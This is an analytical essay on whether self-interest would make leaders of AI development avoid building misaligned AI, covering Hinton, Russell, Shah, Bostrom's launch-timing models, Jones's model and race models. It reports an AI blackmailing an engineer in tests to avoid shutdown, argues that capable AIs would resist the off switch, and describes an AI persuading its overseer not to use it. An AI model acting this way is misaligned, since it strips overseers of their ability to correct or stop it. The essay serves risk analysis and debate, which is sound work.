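# Would self-interest make any AI leader avoid building misaligned AI?

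## The claim that any leader would fear its own AI

According to the self-interest argument, whoever leads the development of advanced AI will avoid building a system that escapes human control, because they would be among its victims. Even a dictator or chief executive who cares nothing for the public wants to stay alive and in power. If the argument holds, the character of the people in charge matters less than one might fear, at least for this danger.

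Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. The leading actor is the company, government or project closest to building superintelligence, together with whoever makes its decisions. Misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend and would reject. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system. A misaligned system that its owners can switch off is a faulty product and need not be a catastrophe. The danger begins when the system is capable enough to stop them from switching it off.

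### Why the maker has no exemption

In the usual account, a machine can be dangerous without being malevolent. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, locate the risk in deploying an optimisation process more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, a problem they trace to a 1960 statement by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave an example in a Future of Life Institute debate, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). People asked to list what they value don't mention a blue sky, because nobody is proposing to change it. A powerful optimiser working from that list would treat the sky's colour as free to vary, and would push it to an extreme if that produced slightly more of something on the list. A longer list helps less than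 one would hope because, Russell argued, someone who writes down a thousand things has probably missed a million more.

Training can also produce unintended goals, even when nobody writes down a bad objective. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah compared this to evolution in an interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but humans have many other goals.

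In an interview with Jany Hejuan Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, explained why such a system would resist correction. He said that anyone who wants to get to America must first get to an airport, and that an AI agent able to set itself such intermediate goals will work out that it has to stay in existence to achieve anything else. He pointed to tests in which an AI system resorted to blackmail after learning from emails that an engineer might switch it off and that the same engineer seemed to be having an affair.

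Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist on the other side of the 2020 debate, thinks this reasoning is fallacious. He points out that his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings. These are fair counterexamples to the idea that every complex system must preserve itself, but they are weaker against the narrower claim about capable planners, since a phone makes no plans that depend on its staying dry. Russell (2019) argues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that a machine would avoid the off switch even without a survival instinct, because it would fail at its task if someone pressed it.

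All of this applies to the AI's maker too. If anything, the maker is the first obstacle, because the maker holds the off switch, the passwords and the means of retraining. Holding the switch also offers little protection. Hinton expects a system far more persuasive than any human to talk the person in charge of the switch out of using it, perhaps by arguing that a shutdown would cut off the electricity and starve the world.

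In its strongest form, the argument is that leaders couldn't escape the harm from a superintelligence outside human control. Most dangerous technologies let their owners shift the harm onto other people. A factory owner can live upwind of the chimney, and a general can aim the missile at another country. But whoever won the race to build an uncontrolled superintelligence would lose along with their rivals, since a fortune or an army is worth nothing to an owner who can no longer command it. Selfishness might even make a leader more careful. An autocrat has more power to lose than most people, and has usually survived by not tolerating anyone stronger.

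The argument covers only a leader's fear of AI that disobeys. That fear would not protect people from a cruel leader with an obedient AI, and Hinton himself warns that a government in control of AI will find it very easy to suppress dissent.

### Hinton on rival governments

Hinton left Google in May 2023 and has since pressed this point on governments. "We're all in the same boat with respect to the existential threat," he told a conference that month, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Two years later in Shanghai, he said that all countries want to stop AI taking over from people, and predicted that any country that found a good method would happily share it, according to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*.

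Hinton gave the fullest version of this argument in his conversation with Zhao in December 2025. He said that governments cooperate where their interests align and compete where they do not. He sees no chance of rival states cooperating on cyberattacks, fake videos or autonomous weapons, where their interests are opposed, but he thinks their interests coincide on AI takeover. He also thinks countries can safely share what they learn about preventing it, because making an AI smarter and making it not want control are more or less separate problems. Each country could set up a research institute with access to its own best system, test methods there, and share the results without revealing how the system works. Hinton's usual precedent is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to avoid a nuclear war that neither wanted. He gave Zhao the example of the space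 station, on which Washington and Moscow cooperated while getting along very badly.

China is the test case for this claim. Hinton thinks its leaders are more likely than Washington's to understand the threat, because many of them trained as engineers. A ruling party that tolerates no rival at home would also have an obvious motive to avoid building an AI that could become one. Some of Beijing's statements are consistent with that motive. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must remain "always under human control" and called for constantly refined measures "to forestall loss of control".

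It is less clear what Xi meant by that. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, counts the speech as Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically in AI. But "controllable" has long been used in Chinese AI policy, and it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She does not think the speech settles whether the leadership worries about misalignment as safety researchers understand it. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, observes that Chinese officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged, and began to speak differently as the models neared the frontier. The change could reflect fear that grew as the models became more capable, or a wish to lead international bodies,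 and Lu leaves the question open.

Hinton's prediction was first tested in September 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi met in Washington. They agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the Chinese text says simply "AI". Both governments' statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. Hinton had told Zhao that he expected no American collaboration while Trump was president, so this is more than he expected, but it is much less than the shared research he had in mind.

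Then in November the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in major military decisions made with AI, though neither side explained how (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Hinton had listed autonomous weapons among the subjects on which rivals would never cooperate. His division between issues where rivals' interests align and issues where they conflict therefore looks too neat, although two thin agreements are little evidence to judge it by.

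Hinton holds that no government wants an AI takeover, but he does not claim that governments will therefore avoid building AI that might carry one out. In 2023 he said that it might be rational to stop developing AI but that hoping for this was naive, because companies and countries compete. In December 2024 he put the chance that AI leads to human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 percent. He sees shared fear as a reason to expect governments to work together on the problem, but thinks this work may come too late.

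### Engineers who would know better

Older versions of the argument concern engineers more than heads of state. In the 2020 debate, Pinker dismissed the standard cautionary tales, such as an AI that cures cancer by inducing tumours in human test subjects, as too silly to guard against. He called giving an untested system one vague goal and control over the planet's infrastructure "so self-evidently moronic" that nobody needs to warn engineers against it. He quoted Russell's own remark that people just call it building bridges, not building bridges that don't fall down.

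This argument appeals to competence more than to fear, and Russell attacked it on those grounds. Testing is less reliable than it sounds, since Intel ran billions of test calculations on its Pentium chip and still missed an arithmetic error. Clever people also deploy bad objectives. Russell recalled an online exchange with Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook. LeCun saw no real risk because only a very foolish developer would give a powerful system the wrong objective and then release it worldwide. Russell asked whether optimising for clicks counted. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped doing that years ago and, when Russell asked why, said that it was the incorrect objective.

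The story undermines Pinker's claim about engineers. It does less to undermine the self-interest argument, because the harm from chasing clicks fell mainly on users and the public while Facebook prospered. Chernobyl, Russell's other example, is more relevant to that argument. The reactor exploded even though its operators were inside the plant and had strong selfish reasons to keep it safe.

Pinker had attributed safety to the "culture of safety" in advanced societies. Russell replied that this culture, when it works, consists of people pointing out how a design could fail, so one cannot cite it as a reason for them to keep quiet. By the end, the two disagreed less than their heated exchange suggests. Pinker allowed that he had perhaps overestimated the common sense of the AI community. Russell said he did not find destruction by superintelligent AI particularly plausible, since there would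 probably be early warnings and then strong restrictions. This is close to the self-interest argument, except that someone has to raise the alarm first.

The most direct statement of this claim is in a 2019 interview with Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the Berkeley centre that Russell founded. Shah said the institutions developing AI would be careful, because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. This was one of his reasons for guessing, very roughly, that there was a 90 percent chance that advanced AI would not cause extinction by acting against humans, even without extra effort from people motivated by concern for the long-term future. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, thought the figure unusually high.

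Shah also rejected the comparison with nuclear deterrence. In a nuclear standoff, each side needs to be able to hurt the other, so each can gain from building a more frightening weapon. An AI disaster would also harm whoever caused it, so threatening a rival with one makes little sense. Even if the United States and China both believed that whichever got there first would "win the universe", Shah expected them to behave much less recklessly than the prize alone would suggest, because extinction is worse than coming second.

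But he was optimistic mostly because he expected AI to improve gradually. In that case it should fail in small ways before it fails in fatal ones, and frightened developers could learn from the small failures. If AI improved suddenly, leaders might get no warning, and self-interest would then do little to help them. Asked to imagine AI going from below human level to far above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at perhaps 70 percent, though he trusted that number even less than his others.

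### Five premises

Pulled apart, the argument needs five things to be true.

1. The failure would reach the leader.
2. The leader would see it coming.
3. The leader values survival or power above what the AI offers.
4. The leader can act on the fear.
5. No rival pushes harder.

The claim requires them together, and because it is about *any* leader, it requires them for everyone who gets close to superintelligence. A single exception would disprove it, but not the more modest claim that self-interest makes leaders more careful than they would otherwise be, which is roughly what Shah defended.

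Whether the failure would harm the leader depends partly on how AI systems behave when their goals go wrong and how fast the damage spreads. Sudden extinction would kill the leader along with everyone else. Shah described a slower failure, in which AI systems take over more and more of the economy because they run it better, without any deception, and people eventually find that they have little say. An elderly ruler could live out a comfortable life in the early stages of that process.

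The evidence on whether leaders would foresee the danger concerns both machines and people. Tests of AI systems can show whether deception appears early and in forms that developers catch. Shah said he would be surprised if it did not, but when Bergal suggested that developers might miss or misread the signs, he admitted that he had no particular argument against this. Research on overconfidence and the record of past accidents offer evidence about whether leaders heed the signs they do get. Rulers may be particularly likely to ignore them, because someone who has spent decades controlling gifted subordinates can easily and wrongly conclude that they would be good at controlling machines.

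Shah assumed that extinction is worse than losing a race, and for most people it surely is. But a leader has to weigh a *chance* of disaster against a very large prize, so the premise about values depends partly on how big a chance a purely selfish person would rationally accept. It also depends on leaders' character, and the evidence on that comes from studies of rulers and executives and from histories of leaders who risked their own destruction.

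The argument also requires leaders to act on their fear. Hinton called Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg irresponsible, but said that the other heads of large AI companies know the risks, would like to reduce them, and are in a very difficult position. If that is right, some leaders already have the fear that the argument predicts but aren't free to act on it. The relevant evidence is how companies and governments have treated people who tried to stop a dangerous project, and what AI leaders do when caution means giving something up.

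A leader who sees the danger, fears it and has the power to stop may still continue, believing that if they stop, someone else's AI will cause the disaster anyway. Assessing the effect of this rivalry requires models of races, experiments in which players risk a shared loss, and the diplomatic record. After the September summit, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but both have also professed the value of AI for global competition. Earlier that month, Trump had told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins with AI wins."

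## How much risk a purely selfish leader would accept

The simplest case is a leader who has no rivals, knows exactly how dangerous the AI is, and cares about nobody else. Self-interest gives this leader a reason not to gamble with their own life, but also a reason to go ahead, because without superintelligence they will die within a few decades, and a superintelligence that worked might prevent that. Their risk tolerance, meaning the highest probability of AI disaster at which they would still go ahead, can be very high, though it depends heavily on a few assumptions about what they want and how long they expect to live.

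### Forty years against 1,400

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the danger of misaligned AI to a wide audience, analyzes this trade-off in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery that may kill a patient sooner than the disease would, but without which the disease will be fatal. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which other writers have used, because avoiding the surgery isn't safe either.

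His first model allows two choices, to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he supposes that new medicine will hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With p as the probability of failure, launching raises the leader's life expectancy when

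(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any p below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. At 97 percent, the leader has a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years, which is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 they would give up.

The cutoff is this high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the leader's 40, the cutoff would fall to 33 percent. Bostrom also considers cases where life after success is better, not just longer. With 20 extra years, a life twice as good raises the cutoff to 67 percent, and a life ten times as good raises it to 93 percent. He has health and abundance in mind, but for a selfish leader the improvement could just as well be absolute power. Someone who already has wealth and power has less to gain from a better life, so for many leaders the extra time is probably the larger temptation.

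### What waiting buys

The 97 percent figure shows only that launching now beats never launching. A leader without rivals could also launch in five years, when the AI might be safer, and the figure doesn't show that launching now is better than waiting.

Bostrom's second model adds that option. The safety progress rate, g, is the proportion by which the risk of disaster falls with each year of waiting. Each year of delay makes the launch safer, but the leader might die of something else in the meantime. The leader does best by launching once the remaining risk has fallen to

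p\* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the leader's yearly death rate before success (1/40, or 2.5 percent), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is g converted to a continuous rate, −ln(1 − g). If g is 10 percent, the threshold is about 19 percent. A leader who faces a 50 percent risk today would wait a little over nine years, then launch with nearly a one in five chance of dying.

So the option of waiting makes the leader far more cautious than the fear of death does in the first model, but its effect depends on how fast safety research progresses. If the risk halves every year, the leader waits about four years and launches when the risk is around 3 percent. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, a leader facing a 50 percent risk launches immediately, because waiting would reduce the risk too little. With no safety progress at all, the leader in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*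 launches immediately even at a 95 percent risk. A selfish leader who thinks safety research won't reduce the risk therefore has less reason to wait than one who thinks it will.

Assuming that safety improves at a constant rate is a simplification. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a superintelligent system exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers can then test the system itself. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first few months, at 25 percent for the next year, and slowly after that. A leader who faces a 50 percent risk at the start pauses for about 16 months and launches with a risk of roughly 26 percent. Bostrom's slogan for this pattern is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Self-interest does make this leader cautious, but the pause ends when the quick gains run out, which may be long before the AI is safe.

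### Impatience can slow a leader down

A discount rate measures how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed. Impatient leaders have high discount rates, and whether this makes them reckless depends on what they hope to gain.

Suppose first that life after success is longer than life now but no better. An impatient leader then loses little by waiting, because the next few decades are equally good either way and the centuries that success would add are too far off to count for much. A failed launch, however, would take away those decades, which an impatient leader values most. Discounting therefore favours delay. With a 50 percent starting risk and 10 percent yearly safety progress, a 3 percent discount rate lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3, and a 5 percent rate to 12.5.

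Now suppose that life after success is twice as good. Every year of delay also postpones that better life, which matters a great deal to an impatient leader, so impatience in this case brings the launch forward. In the same example, the wait falls from 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5 percent to 6.7 years at 3 percent and 5.7 years at 5 percent.

Bostrom's equations imply that a higher discount rate speeds up the launch when life after success is more than 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/r times as good as life before it. This threshold is about 1.23 if safety progresses at 10 percent a year and about 3.4 if it progresses at 1 percent. So when safety research is going reasonably well, impatience becomes dangerous even if the leader expects only a modest improvement in life.

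With a 3 percent discount rate and 10 percent yearly progress, this leader would not launch while the risk was above 34 percent, even if life after success would be infinitely good. The better that life would be, the more reason the leader has to make sure of getting it.

All of this assumes that the leader discounts the future at a steady rate. People often discount the immediate future much more sharply than the distant future. Bostrom points out that a leader who does this could keep postponing the launch indefinitely. He thinks competition would probably prevent such procrastination, but worries about it where a single actor is dominant, as in the case considered here. His concern is that delay would forfeit the benefits of superintelligence, but it would also make a selfish leader less likely to build misaligned AI.

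### Reluctance to stake one's life

A person who values every extra year equally would take a gamble with a 51 percent chance of doubling their remaining life and a 49 percent chance of immediate death. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept it. Risk aversion, γ, measures how quickly extra gains lose value to a person. Bostrom values x years of life at x raised to the power 1 − γ. If γ is 0, all years count equally, and a higher γ makes later years count for less. He takes values of γ between 0.15 and 0.35 from health economics studies, with 0.26 as the middle case.

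If the leader must choose between building AI now and never building it, a γ of 0.26 lowers the cutoff from 97 percent to about 93 percent. Its effect on waiting is also moderate. The table shows the results from different versions of the model for a leader who faces a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year.

| What the leader cares about | Wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life, all equal | 9.4 years | 19% |
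| The same, with a 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Discounted years, twice as good after success | 6.7 years | 25% |
| The same, with γ = 0.26 | 8.4 years | 21% |

None of these versions makes the leader safe to live under. But the risk aversion in the last row is mild. By this formula, someone with a γ of 0.26 would still accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death in exchange for doubling their remaining life. Many people would surely refuse. Applying the same curve to a life of 1,400 years is also questionable, because nobody has had to choose between lives of that length. A leader who thinks a few more good decades would be plenty is closer to Bostrom's 60-year case, where the cutoff is 33 percent, than to his headline figure.

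Bostrom rejects the idea that life loses its value once a person has had a full share of it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This suggests that old people want more time, but also that they would be unwilling to gamble with the time they have. It therefore isn't clear evidence that an old ruler would want to launch.

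### The old, the sick and the insecure

Many rulers can expect to live less than the 40 years the average person has left. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should, other things equal, prefer an earlier launch. They have less to lose, and the old and sick may not live long enough to benefit from a later, safer one. Healthy young people can wait longer for better odds.

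A simpler model, which Bostrom credits to Binder (2021), makes the effect of age easier to see. It compares the danger of launching with the danger of waiting. The background hazard, h, is the yearly chance that a leader who does not build the AI dies or loses what they value. Suppose the leader cares only about reaching the successful outcome and places no value, positive or negative, on life before it. The chance of surviving until year t is e^(−ht), and the chance that a launch in that year succeeds is 1 − p. The leader wants to maximize the product of the two.

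Waiting a little longer costs the leader h × (1 − p) a year, because they may not be there for a launch that would have worked. It gains them g × p a year, because the risk of disaster shrinks. The best moment to launch comes when these are equal:

h × (1 − p) = g × p, which gives p = h / (h + g)

Suppose a leader is in their seventies, with a yearly death rate of about 3 percent, and g is 10 percent. When the risk of disaster is 30 percent, waiting another year lowers it by 3 percentage points, but the leader might die that year, which takes 2.1 points off their chance of living to see a success. The gain is larger than the loss, so the leader waits. When the risk is 20 percent, the gain is 2 points and the loss is 2.4, so the leader should already have launched. The gain and the loss are equal when the risk is about 23 percent.

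| Whose hazard | h per year | Risk accepted at launch | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity, from other causes of extinction | 0.1% | 1% | 39 years |
| A leader aged 40 | 0.2% | 2% | 32 years |
| A leader in their seventies | 3% | 23% | 8 years |
| A ruler who fears overthrow | 10% | 50% | None |

The row for the 40-year-old is too optimistic, because it assumes the leader's death rate stays at its age-40 level throughout a 32-year wait. If the rate instead climbs steadily to 3 percent by age 75, the leader will launch in their late fifties, when the remaining risk is about 8 percent. That is still much lower than 23 percent, but well above what would suit humanity.

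The last row assumes that the ruler considers losing power as bad as dying. The row also weakens the idea that autocrats will be careful because they have so much to lose. Having a lot to lose makes people careful when they can keep it by refusing the gamble, but a ruler with a one in ten chance of losing power each year may lose everything by waiting.

Impatience raises the risk a selfish leader would accept, just as danger does. In Bostrom's equations, when the prize is extremely valuable, the discount rate adds to h. A 40-year-old with a 3 percent discount rate would accept a risk of about 24 percent, roughly the same as a perfectly patient leader in their seventies, so age alone is a poor guide to who would gamble.

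A partial advance in safety research can tempt a selfish leader to launch while the risk to everyone else is still high, and this can raise the overall chance of disaster. Suppose the threatened ruler faces a 60 percent risk of disaster, and so waits for it to fall to 50 percent. That takes nearly two years, during which the ruler has about a one in six chance of being overthrown. If a more cautious successor would cancel the launch, the overall chance of disaster is about 42 percent. Now suppose somebody publishes a technique that immediately cuts the risk to 45 percent. The ruler launches today, and the overall chance of disaster rises slightly, from about 42 to 45 percent. This result depends on the successor being cautious.

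Better medicine would reduce the risk a selfish leader would accept. If ordinary treatments cut the older leader's death rate from 3 percent to 0.3 percent, that risk falls from 23 percent to about 3 percent. Bostrom suggests that, for people in general, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if we became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years. But impatience limits this effect. With a 3 percent discount rate, even a fall in the death rate to one in 1,400 does not lengthen his recommended pauses dramatically.

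### Money tempts less than extra years

Bostrom's leader takes the risk to live longer, whereas the Stanford economist Charles Jones first considered people who take it to get richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he asks how long a society should run an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. The number of people cancels out of the calculation because everyone gains from growth and loses if the world ends, so the model applies equally well to one selfish person.

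Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the risk. Jones values a year of life for an average American at about $250,000, which is six times consumption per person. This ratio rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, and they should switch the AI off when it reaches ten.

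How soon that happens depends on γ, which for Jones measures how quickly extra *consumption* loses value. With a γ of 1 (logarithmic utility), the ratio rises very slowly, so people run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a total extinction risk of 33 percent. With a γ of 2, they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have accepted a 4 percent risk. With a γ of 3, they accept a 2 percent risk. The result is very sensitive to the yearly risk figures, which Jones says are made up. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, nobody in the table would switch the AI on, even with a γ of 1.

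When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good money can make a life. In a second model, where the whole extinction risk comes at once, Jones finds that even infinite consumption is worth a risk of only about 7 percent when γ is 2, and 2.6 percent when it is 3. Leaders who are already rich have even less reason to risk their lives for money. With a γ of 2, someone who consumes ten times the American average values a year of life at 69 times their much larger yearly consumption. They would refuse to run Jones's AI if it carried a yearly extinction risk above about 0.15 percent. If superintelligence offered only wealth, the self-interest argument would look quite strong.

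If the AI also lengthens life by halving the yearly death rate, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the acceptable one-off risk rises from 4.9 percent to 29 percent when γ is 2, and from 1.9 percent to 26.5 percent when γ is 3. Jones explains that deaths from disease and deaths from AI are "in the same units", so reductions in one can directly offset increases in the other. Even a leader who has no use for another billion dollars may want to live another century.

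Most of that jump follows from arithmetic. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year, so with a 1 percent annual death rate the future is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 discounted years. Cutting the death rate to 0.5 percent raises that to about 67. Giving up 50 such years for a chance of 67 makes sense if the risk is below 25 percent, however rich the person is. Someone in their seventies with a 3 percent death rate, hoping for the same 0.5 percent, starts with only 25 discounted years and would accept a risk of about 62 percent.

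Jones's γ and Bostrom's γ share a name and a formula, but Jones's measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, while Bostrom's measures how quickly extra years of life do. A person can lose interest in a second yacht very quickly while still wanting an eightieth year almost as much as a seventieth, so the difference between the two values doesn't show that Jones's people are ten times as cautious as Bostrom's. Jones's values also can't be used in Bostrom's formula. When γ is 1 or more, that formula makes immediate death infinitely bad, so the leader would refuse any chance of it, however tiny, and no one lives like that. Jones avoids the problem by adding a constant that makes being alive worth a finite amount more than being dead.

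Jones warns that none of his results are predictions or recommendations (Stanford GSB Insights, 2024). They still help show that a leader would tolerate very high risk only with either a desire for wealth that hardly weakens as they get richer or a serious hope of living much longer.

### Harms that fall on other people

In these models, ignoring everyone else's death doesn't by itself raise the risk a selfish leader would accept. Bostrom's 97 percent applies to the average person alive today, because everyone who might die in a disaster would also live far longer after a success. A benevolent ruler who cared equally about all living people, and only about them, would reach the same figure.

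The difference comes from who gets the benefits and who has time to wait for them. A selfish leader has no reason to share the new medicine, and if they keep it, everyone else bears the risk without benefiting. Even if they share it, a leader in their seventies will want to launch the AI when most of the population would be better off waiting.

Bostrom also deliberately leaves out future generations, which is a larger omission because he considers only the interests of people who already exist. Extinction would prevent every later life, so someone who cares about those lives has much more reason to wait. Under Binder's rule, a leader whose goal is humanity's long-term survival would launch at about 1 percent risk, while the leader in their seventies would launch at 23 percent, some three decades earlier. A leader who loves a grandchild, or wants a dynasty to last, will be somewhere in between.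 That leader isn't purely selfish in the sense used here, though many people would still call them selfish.

A selfish leader might accept more risk if they expected to survive the disaster. Bostrom's probabilities refer to human extinction, but he thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. He concludes that the tolerable chance of *misalignment* could be higher than 97 percent, and plausibly as high as 100. A ruler might make a similar calculation about a disaster that mostly kills other people. Suppose the leader in their seventies expects to escape half of all possible disasters and to do as well afterwards as if the launch had succeeded. That leader would accept a 46 percent chance of disaster, twice the earlier figure, because only half of that risk threatens them. The assumption is generous, since a ruler who survives in a bunker may have nothing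 left to rule. But the self-interest argument is weakest when the leader expects to survive, and that expectation may be wrong.

Some failures, such as becoming the permanent prisoner of one's own AI, could be worse than death, and fear of them would make a selfish leader more cautious. Bostrom's models treat immediate death as the worst outcome, but a superintelligence able to keep people alive for centuries could also keep them alive in misery. If failure meant a life bad enough to cancel out 1,400 good years, the highest risk a selfish leader would accept in his simplest model would drop from 97 percent to about 49 percent.

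### Objections to the arithmetic

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's paper abhorrent. In *Full speed ahead!* he objects that it leaves out future people, whose welfare had been central to Bostrom's earlier work, and that it does not address consent. He thinks nobody should take such a step without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself an excuse, since Bostrom can say he was only exploring one moral perspective.

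Other critics illustrate the moral problem by pointing out that, in Bostrom's simplest model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is exactly as good as a certainty that 97 percent of people die and the rest live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call the second option monstrous. But it leaves survivors who could have descendants, so anyone who cares even slightly about the future should think the first option is worse.

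Bostrom has replied that he does not recommend a 97 percent risk and that calling it acceptable would be misleading. The simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy under its assumptions, and he built the later models because it leaves so much out. He also thinks there may be a moral difference between killing people by lottery and allowing a technology to progress, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. The paper states that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. This is a fair defence against the charge of recommending a 97 percent gamble, although the slogan about moving swiftly to harbour sounds like advice.

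Most of these objections don't matter for predicting how a selfish leader would behave. A ruler who cares about nobody else will not be stopped by the interests of future people or the absence of a global vote. The model leaves out such concerns, which makes it a disturbing guide to public policy but a reasonable description of such a ruler.

One of Häggström's objections does matter for predicting how leaders will act. He doubts that people want what the model assumes they want. He thinks that most people, if asked what chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would find the question absurd and wouldn't accept even 1 percent. He offers no survey, and people's first reaction to a strange question may not be their settled view. But he is right that the formulas don't show that real people value years in the distant future enough to risk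 dying next year for them. If leaders share the ordinary reaction, they will be far more careful than Bostrom's figures suggest. Whether they share it depends on the kind of people who become leaders, which can't be worked out from a formula.

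## How rivals change a selfish leader's choice

Bostrom's leader could wait while safety research made progress, because nobody else would build the AI in the meantime. A leader with rivals has reasons to hurry, because the leader may die in a disaster that someone else's AI causes or end up at the mercy of a rival whose AI obeys.

Game theorists have built several models of this problem, and all of them imply that competition can push selfish leaders into risks they would otherwise avoid. The models differ on whether fear of disaster can prevent a race, which depends largely on how much worse a disaster is than losing the race.

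### Cutting corners despite the fear

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

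In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, the enmity, measures how bad a rival's success is for the team. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

A team without rivals would choose complete safety here, because precautions only slow it down and the model leaves out aging. All the risk therefore comes from competition, not from the leader's mortality as in Bostrom's model.

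Each team's skill varies at random between 0 and μ. When μ is large, differences in skill usually matter more than anything a team could gain by cutting corners. In the first case, no team knows any team's skill, including its own. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation, because organisations knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was.

If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e × s to the team, because the AI works with probability s whoever builds it, and the team values its own success more than a rival's by e. But the team also faces more danger in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n when there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when

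e × s / μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety. With μ at 1, two bitter enemies (e = 1) each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five such teams, the chance is 80 percent. Two milder rivals (e = 0.5) take no risk.

The two bitter enemies gain nothing by cutting precautions. Each wins half the time, as it would if both took full precautions, but half of the victories now end in disaster. Yet neither team would do better by restoring full precautions alone. If its enemy kept its precautions at 0.5, the team would win only one time in eight, which is worse for it than its current one in four chance of a safe victory.

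### What a lead does

A team can be more careful if it is ahead and everyone knows it. Suppose the leading team has a lead of Δ and uses safety s. To overtake it, the second team would have to reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ. Overtaking would then be worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The second team stays put as long as the leader's safety is no higher than

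s = Δ / e

The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 100 percent. A lead of 1 equals the whole advantage a team could gain by dropping every precaution. Between bitter enemies (e = 1), a leader with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of only 20 percent, so the winner causes a disaster four times out of five. Between milder rivals (e = 0.5), a leader with the same lead chooses 40 percent. Once the lead is as large as e, the leader takes no risk.

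So a selfish leader takes precautions when it is far ahead but drops them when a rival is close behind. This is why teams can become less safe when they know more about each other. The table gives the average chance of disaster, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
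| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

The milder rivals are perfectly safe only when they don't know any team's skill, including their own. When teams know just their own skill, the weak ones take risks. When they know everyone's, the danger comes from close contests, which are common even among highly skilled teams. This is why full information is twice as dangerous as private information in the last row.

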